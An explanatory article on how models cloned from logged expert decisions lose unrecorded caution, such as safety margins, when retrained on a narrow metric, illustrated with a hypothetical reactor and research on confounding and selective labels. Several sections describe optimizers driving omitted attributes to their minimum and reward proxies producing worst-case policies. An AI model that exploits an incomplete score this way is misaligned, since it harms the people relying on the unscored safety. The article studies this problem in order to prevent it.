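# Hidden objectives in logged human decisions when models are retrained to optimize a new metric

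## What does a log of expert decisions contain, and what does it leave out?

Hidden objectives in logged human decisions are aims and limits that guided people's choices but do not appear in the records of those choices. They become a problem when an organization trains a model on the records and then retrains it to raise a score, such as output or speed. The people who made the decisions usually had several goals. A chemical plant operator, for example, wants high output but also a pure product, undamaged equipment and no accidents. A model trained on that operator's settings reproduces some of the operator's caution, because the caution shaped the settings. But the model has no representation of the reasons for that caution, and retraining it to raise the score can remove the caution.

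Such a model is trained on a log, which is a stored record of situations, the actions people took in them and, usually, some outcomes. Chemical plants keep their logs in databases called process historians. These hold many repetitions of the same start-up or product change, run by different operators or under differently adjusted automatic controllers (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*). A hospital's treatment histories can also serve as a log. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the situation is the patient's symptoms and test results, and the action is the physician's choice of test or treatment.

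Researchers write one entry of a log as $(s, a, s', r)$: a situation $s$, an action $a$, the situation $s'$ that followed, and a reward $r$, a number that grades the step. In a plant, the first three come from instruments and people. The reward typically comes from a formula that an analyst applies to the other columns, and it determines what the model is trained to achieve. These formulas can be narrow. Chan and colleagues use a simulated start-up of a polymerization reactor, where the reward rises as polymer concentration and temperature approach their targets of 100 kg/m³ and 350 K. The formula has no penalty for moving the actuators, the devices that adjust feed and cooling, so the researchers had to check actuator activity separately. An operator who moved the controls gently to spare the equipment would get no extra reward for doing so.

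A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The behavior policy gives these probabilities for the people whose decisions were logged, and usually nobody has written it down. In a process plant, it could be any combination of manual operation and supervisory control, according to *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025). It may also be an average that doesn't describe any individual. If one operator runs a vessel at 174 °C and another at 178 °C, averaging their pooled decisions gives 176 °C, which neither of them prefers.

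### Two routes from a log to a model

One route begins with imitation. Behavior cloning means training a model to predict the logged action from the recorded situation. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) gives the standard formula:

$$\hat{\pi}_\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$$

Cloning picks the candidate policy that makes the actions in the log $D$ most probable. The reward $r$ does not enter the formula, so an action that ended badly counts as much as one that ended well. That is tolerable only if the people in the log were good at their work, and according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, cloning does assume expert data. Engineers then tune the clone, training it further so that actions that score high on the new metric become more likely. The experts may not have been trying to maximize that metric.

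The other route skips imitation as a goal. Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) means learning a decision rule that maximizes a reward from a fixed log, without trying any new actions. The quantity to maximize is the expected sum of rewards over a run,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, normally a little below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. Here the new metric takes the place of $r$. An analyst can take ten years of old batches, compute the yield of each, and ask for the policy with the highest expected yield, whatever the operators of those years had in mind. Mediocre records are usable too, since the reward separates good steps from bad ones. But a policy that is to beat the log has to depart from it somewhere, and Levine and colleagues therefore describe offline RL as a matter of answering "what if"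 questions about actions that nobody took.

HOFLON, the system that Durkin and colleagues built, is a clear case of the second route. They built it because senior operators are retiring and taking with them tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people use in their work but have not stated and may be unable to state. The system learns from old start-ups and product changes to estimate the total reward that will follow an action and to recognize which combinations of situation and action occur in the log. At each step it picks the action with the highest estimated reward, minus penalties for departing from those combinations and for abrupt moves. On a reactor start-up and a paper-machine changeover, its average reward was higher than that of the best run in the historical data.

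The second component models which actions were usual, although Durkin and colleagues describe it as a model of which actions are safe. Usual actions match safe ones only to the extent that the people or controllers in the log stayed within safe bounds, and the component contains no information about where those bounds lie or why.

Industrial projects combine these routes. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) covers one project that trained a controller on records from an industrial distillation column and another that used historical data from a bioprocess. In both, the researchers then continued training online with new experience. For hidden objectives, the order of the training steps matters more than the name of the method. A model that starts by cloning the experts' decisions picks up their caution, though later tuning may weaken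 it. Direct offline RL retains that caution only to the extent that it keeps the new policy close to the logged actions.

### A reactor with two columns in its log

A hypothetical plant runs a chemical reactor in batches. The yield, the share of raw material that becomes product, is 80% at 170 °C and rises by half a percentage point per degree. Heat also creates impurities, and above 180 °C some batches fail a purity test.

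| Temperature of the batch | Yield | Probability of failing the purity test |
|---|---|---|
| 170 °C | 80% | 0 |
| 176 °C | 83% | 0 |
| 180 °C | 85% | 0 |
| 182 °C | 86% | 2% |
| 186 °C | 88% | 20% |
| 190 °C | 90% | 60% |

The operators aim for 176 °C but cannot hit it exactly. Actual temperatures vary around this target with a standard deviation of 2 °C, so about 95 batches in 100 are within 4 °C of it. The log has two columns, temperature and yield.

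Someone who knew the table but not how much the temperature varies would aim for 180 °C and gain two more points of yield with no apparent added risk. Half of the batches would then run hotter than 180 °C. If the failure probability rises linearly between the values in the table, about 1.4% of batches would fail, compared with 0.02% at a target of 176 °C. The four degrees between the operators' target and the point where the failure probability starts to rise are their safety margin, the distance experts keep from a limit because measurements and processes vary.

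Drug manufacturing regulators draw much the same distinction. In the European Medicines Agency's *Questions and answers* (2017) on process parameters, a "normal operating range" is the region around a target that contains ordinary variation, which can't always be controlled. A "proven acceptable range" is a range within which the product meets its quality criteria if the other parameters stay constant. For the reactor, the normal range is roughly 172 to 180 °C, and the upper limit of the acceptable range is also 180 °C. The operators have set their target as high as they can while keeping the normal range within the acceptable one. The log shows only a cluster of temperatures around 176 °C.

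### What the two columns omit

The log does not record purity, an objective the operators were trading against yield. Judged by yield alone, a target of 176 °C looks like nothing more than a two-point loss. The same problem arises in real court decisions. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial weighs the risk that the defendant will not return against the harm of detention. Researchers can see the decision, but as Rambachan (2022) notes in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, they do not know how judges assess that harm.

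A limit works differently, because no gain elsewhere justifies breaking it. Suppose the plant has a rule that no batch may be set to run above 180 °C. Operators under that rule would behave the same way if the product's price doubled, whereas operators who were only balancing purity against yield might raise the temperature slightly. A limit that shapes decisions without appearing in the log or the metric is an implicit constraint. It may still be written down elsewhere. For processes with dangerous chemicals, the United States rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR, the government's online text) requires employers to compile safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, and to evaluate what happens when a process goes outside them. A plant can have that document on file while its historian stores only readings.

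Other limits are harder to write down because they change with conditions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of merging onto a highway. A driver can accept a small gap between cars in slow, dense traffic and decent weather, but the same gap is dangerous at high speed in bad weather. They also warn that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. For the reactor, either a strict temperature ceiling or a strong preference for purity would produce a log centred on 176 °C.

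A log also leaves out information that the operator perceived but the instruments did not store. Böhle, Milkau and Rose (1992), in *Computerized manufacturing and sensory perception*, studied skilled workers at machine tools in German engineering firms and found that they checked for faults largely by sound and touch. One worker said that what exactly they heard "cannot be precisely described and measured". Another regarded the gauge as a way to confirm what they had already noticed by hand. The workers also insisted that two identical machines each have their own peculiarities, which a column for machine type would not record.

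An operator might hear the reactor's coolant pump labouring, expect the temperature to vary more than usual, and set 172 °C for that one batch. Caution in an unusual case like this leaves almost no trace in the log, which shows a batch at about 172 °C with a yield of 81%. Ordinary variation around a target of 176 °C also puts about one batch in 44 at or below that temperature, so a deliberate decision looks the same as a random dip. If the pump problem also affected the outcome, it was an unobserved confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the expert's action and the outcome.

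A pattern in the log may also reflect habit, convenience or bias rather than good judgment, in which case nothing is lost when a model drops it. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) distinguish what an expert does on a given occasion from the expertise itself. They cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. Radiologists may also be prone to the gambler's fallacy, expecting a positive X-ray after a run of negative ones. A model that predicts radiologists' diagnoses learns these faults along with the skill. The data that could separate the two are often missing. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no system for automating medical judgments that took fatigue into account, and such projects typically do not even record how many hours the radiologist had already worked.

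A log can also contain a regular pattern that no expert produced. Chan and colleagues use a log of 100 simulated start-ups run by simple automatic controllers with randomly drawn settings. In every start-up the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, although the benchmark allows anything from 280 to 400 K. In a log from a real plant, a band that narrow would look very much like a safety rule, but here no operator was avoiding the temperatures outside it.

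Rambachan points out that a decision maker may depart from a predictive model's recommendation because of different preferences, private information or a mistake. Without further assumptions, the data cannot show that the departure was a mistake.

The reactor log doesn't record what a failure costs, so even someone with the whole table can't tell whether the lower target is justified. Moving the target from 176 to 178 °C would add one point of yield and raise the failure rate from 0.02% to about 0.23%, so the lower target is worthwhile only if a failed batch costs the plant nearly six times the value of the product in it. That is plausible if impure material would spoil a shared storage tank or stop a customer's production line. If the plant can cheaply reprocess a bad batch, the last two degrees of margin are probably just the previous shift supervisor's preference.

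## Why can a log not show why the experts were cautious?

Adding a third column to the reactor log to record whether each batch passed its purity test would tell an analyst almost nothing about how heat affects purity, or why the operators aim for 176 °C. The operators are good at avoiding failures, so nearly every batch would be recorded as a pass. Three other mechanisms can hide the reasons for caution even where failures are common. Each is easier to follow as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

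### Successful caution removes its own evidence

For the reactor, one arrow runs from the operators' knowledge of the purity limit to their target temperature, another from the target to the actual temperature, and a third from the actual temperature to purity. Below 180 °C, temperature does not affect purity.

Suppose the plant runs 1,000 batches at a target of 176 °C. About 23 exceed 180 °C, roughly 17 of them by less than a degree, and the expected number of purity failures is 0.2. About four in five such logs would contain no purity failures, just like the log of a plant where heat did no harm. Even 23 clean batches above 180 °C are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 12%. Collecting more failures would be slow, since only one is expected in about 5,000 batches, and most would occur a degree or two above the limit, so they would reveal very little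 about 190 °C.

A log contains even less evidence of the reason for caution when operators adjust to changing conditions. Suppose some deliveries of raw material contain a contaminant that makes impurities form at temperatures four degrees lower than usual. Operators who know this aim for 172 °C on those days. Contaminated batches then fail 0.02% of the time, as often as clean ones, so the contaminant would look harmless in a log with columns for contamination and purity.

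Economists call this problem Milton Friedman's thermostat. A house with a good thermostat uses more fuel on cold days and stays at 20 °C. Someone with only the records would find no correlation between fuel and indoor temperature, and might conclude that the furnace does nothing. In the same way, if a central bank perfectly offset every shock to inflation, its interest rates and inflation would look unrelated.

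Control engineers meet the problem when they try to identify a process, meaning to estimate how it responds, from data collected while a controller is running. In the simplest case, let $y$ be the temperature's deviation from its target, $u$ the controller's adjustment and $d$ an outside disturbance:

$$y = g\,u + d, \qquad u = -k\,y$$

The engineer wants to estimate $g$, the effect of an adjustment on the temperature. But the second equation puts every recorded point on the line $y = -u/k$, whose slope depends only on the controller's setting $k$, so fitting a line to the data recovers $k$ but not $g$. The standard remedy is to add to $u$ a small test signal that does not depend on $y$, but operators who are filling orders have little reason to do this.

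### An unrecorded cause of both the action and the outcome

An unobserved confounder affects both the expert's action and the outcome, so it can distort an analyst's estimate of the action's own effect on the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of road or weather conditions that influence both a driver's braking and the chance of an accident. If the log omits ice on the road, braking will appear alongside accidents, and a model could treat braking as their cause.

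The reactor's labouring coolant pump can produce the same reversal. Suppose pump trouble doubles the standard deviation of the temperature to 4 °C, and operators who hear it lower the target to 172 °C. Those batches fail about 0.06% of the time, three times as often as normal batches at 176 °C. Without the lower target, they would have failed about 0.8% of the time, so lowering it prevented more than 90% of the failures. A log that stored targets and purity, but not the sound of the pump, would show only that cooler targets go with more failures.

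The log gives $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s, a]$, the average outcome $Y$ in cases where people chose action $a$ in situation $s$. Evaluating a new policy requires $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s, do(a)]$, the average outcome if someone imposed $a$ regardless of anything unrecorded. With an unobserved confounder, the two can differ, and the second is then generally not identifiable, meaning that a log of any length is compatible with more than one value. Statisticians can still sometimes calculate bounds on that value.

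Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the effect with the video game Pong. A skilled program played with a full view of the screen, but the recordings of its play masked the opponent's position and the score. The program tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the masked recordings than they were. Two versions of a standard learning algorithm trained on these recordings failed to find an effective way to play. A third learner, which practised directly on the masked game without recordings, also failed, so the missing view was itself a serious handicap, but Li and colleagues found that the recordings made learning worse.

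Training a model to imitate the experts does not avoid this problem. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behavior cloning is not guaranteed to match the expert's performance when the clone and the expert have different inputs and unobserved confounders are present. For example, if the clone's inputs do not include the sound of the pump, it will set the temperature to 172 °C at random or never.

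### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known case comes from a 1990s project to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia in the United States, where the disease led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in 1987. The researchers wanted to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis et al., 1997) used records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. The records listed 46 findings for each patient, including whether the patient had asthma. The researchers built eight models on 9,847 of the cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

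The models worked by ordinary standards. Of the roughly 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

A method that produced readable rules revealed the problem. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the method learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than patients in general. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), adds that people with asthma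 probably notice breathing trouble earlier and seek care sooner.

Asthma therefore affected the risk of death in two ways. It raised the risk directly, but it also led doctors to give intensive care, which lowered the risk by more. The data recorded asthma and death but not the care in between, so the models learned the combined effect. The missing variable was the treatment itself rather than a hidden cause of it, which makes this case closer to the contaminated raw material than to the coolant pump. The predictions were accurate for patients who would receive the usual care, but using them to decide whom to send home was dangerous because patients sent home would not receive that care.

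Doctors identified the right explanation because they knew how hospitals handled such patients; nothing in the columns showed which one was right. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the team decided not to use them on patients. Although they could have removed the asthma pattern, they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see, such as one that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method that had learned the same false association with asthma but let them correct it by changing one number.

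Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to the 14,199 cases, and it again associated asthma with lower risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these patterns too, but left the question for later study. Similar gaps in hospital records have since affected studies of sepsis and stroke treatment.

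### Outcomes exist only for the option the expert chose

Another gap in the pneumonia data was that every patient had been admitted to hospital. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) pointed out in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, a rule-learning study from the same project, that a model built on these records had learned to predict who would die in hospital. To apply such predictions to home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption is doubtful for patients with asthma. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have tested it, but the researchers considered one unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

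*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studies this kind of gap, known as the selective labels problem. The facts of a case influence the expert's decision, and the decision determines whether anyone records the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. If $X$ is the recorded facts, $Y$ is the outcome and $D = 1$ is the decision that reveals the outcome, then a model trained on the log estimates $P(Y \mid X, D=1)$, but the user wants $P(Y \mid X)$.

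Statisticians often correct for such gaps by giving extra weight to cases that had little chance of being included. A case with a 5% chance counts twenty times. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of inclusion, and if no unrecorded factor affected both the decision and the outcome. A log contains less evidence about an option when experts agree more firmly that it is unacceptable, and none if they never choose it. New Hampshire, for example, may bar people arrested for murder from release before trial, which would leave no released defendants of this kind to give extra weight to. A log also has no outcomes to weight for a reactor temperature that no operator would ever choose.

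De-Arteaga and colleagues examined the problem with records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the study had outcomes (whether a child was placed outside the home within two years) only for the reports they accepted. In one experiment, the researchers altered the data so that workers rejected every report except those almost certain to be accepted, and were always right to reject. A model trained on the remaining outcomes predicted poorly for the rejected reports, but testing it on the accepted ones did not reveal this. The problem was much smaller with the unaltered data, partly because there were few reports that workers almost always rejected.

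De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating the experts' decision as the truth wherever experts nearly always agree. This can restore some of the missing caution, but it assumes that consistent experts are correct. In the reactor example, it would label every temperature the operators avoided as bad, even if they avoided some only out of habit. De-Arteaga and colleagues left the case of experts who share a mistaken belief for later work.

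### Predicting a decision from its by-products

A clone can also reproduce cautious actions without depending on whatever made the expert cautious. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes, for example for a pedestrian. A model trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light alone. On the road it fails to brake for the pedestrian, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake. The same model drives well when trained with the dashboard covered. This mistake is called causal confusion: the model treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as its cause.

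De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car climbing a hill, a simulated hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on two versions of the same demonstrations, one of which displayed the expert's previous action, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts often repeat an action, so the previous action predicts the current one well. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations kept back for testing. When the networks had to act for themselves, those trained without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the previous action played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

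They also cited an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The model that received the car's recent path predicted held-out demonstrations better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the model without that history.

Their fix needed more than the log. They trained one network to act on any chosen subset of the inputs, then chose a subset either by running the candidates to see which scored well or by asking the expert what to do in selected situations. Running the candidates restored most of the lost performance within tens of trials on the hill and hopping tasks. Asking the expert did not work for the Atari games.

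The problem persists with much larger datasets. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a simulated drone to fly through forests by cloning about 5.5 million frames of an expert planner's flights. On flights held back from training, the clone's typical error was 0.02 metres per second. But it failed all 60 of its test missions, crashing in about half and running out of time in the rest. To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another moment. Swapping the previous command changed the clone's output by 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the camera image changed it by 0.01. The expert had steered around many trees in the demonstrations, and the clone copied those movements almost exactly while barely using the images that showed the trees. When Lee withheld the previous command, the clone copied the drone's measured speed instead.

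Having the expert planner label the situations the drone got into raised the success rate to 21% of 180 missions. A separate safety layer, which keeps a record of nearby obstacles and overrides risky commands, raised it to 52%.

Another approach is to record more about the expert. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eye movements while they played Atari games and drove in a simulator, then trained the clone to focus on the parts of the image they had looked at. The clone's improvement over plain cloning was 179% larger than the next-best method's in the games and 76% larger in driving. Gaze data can show that a driver was watching a pedestrian, but not how much distance the driver meant to keep or why.

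### Two operators with identical logs

Imagine two plants whose reactors have the same relation between temperature and yield. At one, heat creates impurities as in the table, and the operator aims for 176 °C to avoid them. At the other, heat does no harm, and the operator aims for 176 °C because a predecessor did. The temperature varies by the same 2 °C in both reactors. Their two-column logs have the same statistical pattern, and adding a purity column would probably not be enough to tell the plants apart within 1,000 batches.

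The operators' reasons can affect the log only through their actions. If both reasons lead to the same actions in every recorded situation, and the recorded consequences are also the same, any log $D$ is equally probable under either. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{impurity} \mid D)}{P(\text{habit} \mid D)} = \underbrace{\frac{P(D \mid \text{impurity})}{P(D \mid \text{habit})}}_{=\,1} \times \frac{P(\text{impurity})}{P(\text{habit})}$$

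The log does not change the odds between the two explanations, whether it holds a hundred batches or a million. More batches only make the estimate of the behavior policy more precise. An analyst who extended the yield line to 190 °C would make the same recommendation to both plants. If both followed it, the second plant would gain seven points of yield, while more than half of the first plant's batches would fail.

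Real logs are seldom this uniform, and the argument applies only while the two reasons lead to the same actions. Suppose both plants switch to a catalyst that prevents impurities up to 190 °C. An operator who was avoiding impurities can now raise the target, whereas one who was following habit will probably leave it alone. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) frames this as a causal question about how the expert's action would change if someone intervened to set the situation. The frequencies in a log may not answer that question, because recorded variables can reflect unrecorded context. If the new catalyst came with a new manual that specified a higher temperature, both operators might raise their targets, and the logs would still match.

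## What is lost when a model trained on experts is tuned to a new metric?

Suppose engineers at the plant where heat does create impurities train a model to imitate the operators' decisions. This clone aims for 176 °C, as the operators did. The engineers then tune it to raise yield, the only outcome in the log. If the tuned model extends the logged yield line to higher temperatures, it recommends 190 °C, the hottest setting the plant's controls accept, and forecasts a yield of 90%.

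The model correctly forecasts that 90% of the raw material becomes product at 190 °C, but 60% of the batches fail the purity test, so only 36% of the raw material becomes product that passes. A batch that ran at exactly 180 °C would have given 85%. Better data on yield would not have prevented this loss, because the model already predicted yield correctly.

### Why the safety margin goes first

Tuning often works in small steps, so it is possible to trace the order in which things are lost. In a crude version, the engineers run some batches, keep the half with the highest yields, make the average temperature of that half the new target, and repeat. With the usual variation in temperature, each round raises the target by about 1.6 °C. Real algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions more gradually, but in the same direction.

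| Round | Target | Recorded yield | Batches that fail | Yield counting only batches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the clone) | 176.0 °C | 83.0% | 0.02% | 83.0% |
| 1 | 177.6 °C | 83.8% | 0.15% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 179.2 °C | 84.6% | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 180.8 °C | 85.4% | 2.4% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 182.4 °C | 86.2% | 6% | 80.8% |
| 9 | 190 °C (limit of the controls) | 90% | 60% | 36% |

The whole margin is gone after three rounds, while about 98% of batches still pass. A margin lowers yield on every batch, so tuning for yield favors removing it. The margin helps only the few batches that would otherwise have failed, and the yield metric doesn't capture that benefit. Recorded yield rises by 0.8 points in the third round, as it did in the first.

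Even if the engineers added purity to the metric and tuned for the last column of the table, the best target would be about 179 °C, three degrees above the operators' choice. That metric counts only the lost product when a batch fails, and that loss is too small to justify the operators' target.

Care in rare cases disappears for a different reason. Suppose the pump trouble that makes the operators aim for 172 °C occurs in one batch in 100. Their precaution lowers yield by two points in those batches, or 0.02 points on average. A tuned model that drops the precaution gains the 0.02 points, but nobody would see the change in a trial of 1,000 batches, because ordinary temperature variation alone moves the average by about 0.03 points. The extra failures would be just as hard to see, since a target of 176 °C would cause only about one more in every 13,500 batches.

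The two losses also compound. At a target of 180 °C, about 5% of batches with pump trouble fail, compared with 0.06% under the operators' practice. Even then, pump trouble raises the plant's overall failure rate by only about 0.05 percentage points.

Some of the operators' limits would survive the tuning. If the reaction stalls below 160 °C, a model tuned for yield will avoid those temperatures because they lower its score, even if the operators' rule plays no part in the tuning. A limit also survives if the training or the equipment enforces it, for example through an interlock that blocks any setting above 180 °C. Breaking other limits lowers yield only later. Overheating might foul the vessel and reduce yields for the next month. A model tuned on the yield of single batches would not account for that loss, but one tuned on a year's total yield could learn to prevent it.

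### The omitted-attributes theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about scores that leave out something people value. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. A person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute, but the score $\tilde{U}$ depends on only some of them. Limited resources impose a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the constraint binds, having more of one attribute means having less of another. Each attribute $s_i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$.

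The reactor fits this description with two attributes. Let $s_1$ be the yield in percent and $s_2$ the margin in degrees below 180 °C, which becomes negative above that temperature. Half a point of yield costs one degree of margin:

$$C(s) = 2\,(s_1 - 85) + s_2 \le 0$$

The operators' choice is $s = (83, 4)$ and the tuned model's is $(90, -10)$. Both use up the constraint exactly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly without lowering the score and use the freed resources to increase a scored attribute. That would raise the score, so the state could not have been final. In the reactor, at any target below 190 °C, the model can still raise the temperature by a degree and gain half a point of yield.

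A person might not mind this outcome if the omitted attributes mattered little, so the main theorem gives conditions under which the result must be bad. First, for every level of utility $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ must be compact, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, fully optimizing the score leaves the person with utility no higher than any chosen $u$, however low.

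The reasoning resembles the first proof. Because the set of acceptable states is compact, one of them has the highest score. From that state, the system can again raise its score by giving up a little of an omitted attribute for more of a scored one. No acceptable state scores higher, so the new state must be unacceptable. A system that reaches the best possible score therefore ends up outside the acceptable set.

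Compactness excludes cases where the exchange stays worthwhile however far it goes. If each degree of margin were always worth a fixed 0.3 points of yield, giving it up for 0.5 points would be an improvement at any temperature, and optimizing yield alone would do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, with some technical conditions, are enough to rule these cases out. Returns diminish when having more of an attribute makes another unit worth less relative to what must be given up for it. That is plausible for most safety margins, since the tenth degree matters less than the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that where compactness fails, a system can maximize some incomplete score without pushing utility permanently below a given level.

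The theorem describes the end of an unlimited process and doesn't establish when the harm begins. In the reactor, tuning for yield at first raises even the yield of batches that pass, from 83.0% to 84.0%, and the loss comes later. The theorem also assumes that the system can sacrifice every attribute the metric omits to improve one it scores, but a model that sets only the temperature can't raise yield by changing whether operators wear goggles.

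Two remedies follow from the same mathematics. One is to make the system hold the omitted attributes constant while it raises the score. The other is to have a person regularly revise the score to cover whatever currently matters most, which works if the system wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the revisions. Both require someone to observe the omitted attributes, which is impossible from a log with two columns. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the theorem with other work on a blunter option, limiting how strongly the system optimizes at all.

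### Adding the experts' practices to the score

If the score leaves too much out, the plant could add points for things good operators do. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this can go wrong when the rewarded action is a means to something else.

Their three-state example can be illustrated with a reactor in a plant. In the first state, the reactor is empty and waiting for raw material, and nothing is gained or lost. In the second, it is loaded and hot, and the energy it uses counts as a loss of 1 unit an hour. In the third, the batch is finished, which is worth 100 units. The reactor then goes back to waiting, for about 100 hours on average. Running every batch as soon as possible earns about 0.97 units an hour. An engineer might notice that good operators always get the reactor loaded and hot, and give that state 5 points an hour.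 Keeping the reactor hot and never running the batch then earns 5 points an hour, while running batches earns only about 1. The best policy under the new score makes no product and loses 1 unit an hour on the original measure, which is the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues express the mistake with two functions. The true reward $r$ states what people want for its own sake. The value $V_*$ of a state measures the future rewards it leads to if the system acts well, relative to the long-run average. A score $\hat{r}$ conflates the two if, after rescaling by some $c > 0$ and shifting by some $k$,

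$$c\,\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1.$$

They prove that in the three-state example, even a small fixed $\beta$ produces the worst possible policy if the final reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

Scores of this kind can also come from data. A common method infers rewards from people's choices by assuming they chose whichever option contained more reward. But people also choose options for what they lead to. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose between single steps this way, and the data are unlimited, the method learns $V_*$ itself, up to a constant. An operator who chooses to preheat a vessel would then teach the system that a hot vessel is a goal. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the truly rewarding states are hard to revisit and a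 state that is easy to revisit is valuable only as preparation, but they leave a general proof to later work.

Even a correct statement of what the experts want can work badly as a training target. Missing a case of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is much worse than raising a false alarm, so engineers often train diagnostic models with a loss (the error measure that training reduces) that weights missed cases more heavily. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared this method, using a weight of 99 to 1, with training on the ordinary unweighted loss and applying the weight to the finished predictions. It judged both methods by the weighted loss, which only the first was trained to reduce.

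Weighted training did worse than the later adjustment in all seven comparisons, which covered chest X-rays and standard collections of everyday images. The later adjustment reduced the average weighted loss for pneumonia by 7%, from 0.805 to 0.749, and by about 1% to 27% in the other comparisons. The effect on the final diagnoses was smaller. A measure of their usefulness rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for two other lung and heart findings.

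Autor and colleagues explain this by what the weight does to the incentive to learn. If the true probability of pneumonia is $q$, the prediction that minimizes the weighted loss is

$$p = \frac{99\,q}{99\,q + (1-q)}.$$

With weighted training, a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia gets a prediction of 92%, and a patient with a 50% chance gets 99%. Learning to tell these patients apart improves the model's training score only slightly. Unweighted training rewards accurate estimates of $q$, the patient's chance of pneumonia. The hospital can then apply the formula to those estimates, which amounts to flagging anyone with a chance above 1%.

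By analogy, if a plant's operators know what a failed batch costs, they could train one model to predict yield and another to predict failures, and use the cost only when choosing the temperature. They could then change the cost without retraining either model. However, the result is about classifying images and may not carry over to tuning a clone by reinforcement learning. Someone also has to supply the number 99. If the experts' objective is hidden, the operators have no such number to apply, and a log with almost no failures is poor training data for the model that predicts them.

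### Driving and Diplomacy

Tuning can also add caution that a model trained only by imitation lacks. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) trained a driving model on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities, combining imitation with reinforcement learning on simple rewards. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios that the human data covered thoroughly. In the scenarios where a collision was most likely, the combined method had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone.

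This fits the reactor analysis, because safety was one of the tuning's goals. The experiment compares a policy trained with the reward against one trained without it, so the improvement can be linked to the reward. But fewer failures don't show that the tuned model kept every other habit of a good driver, such as leaving extra room beside a cyclist.

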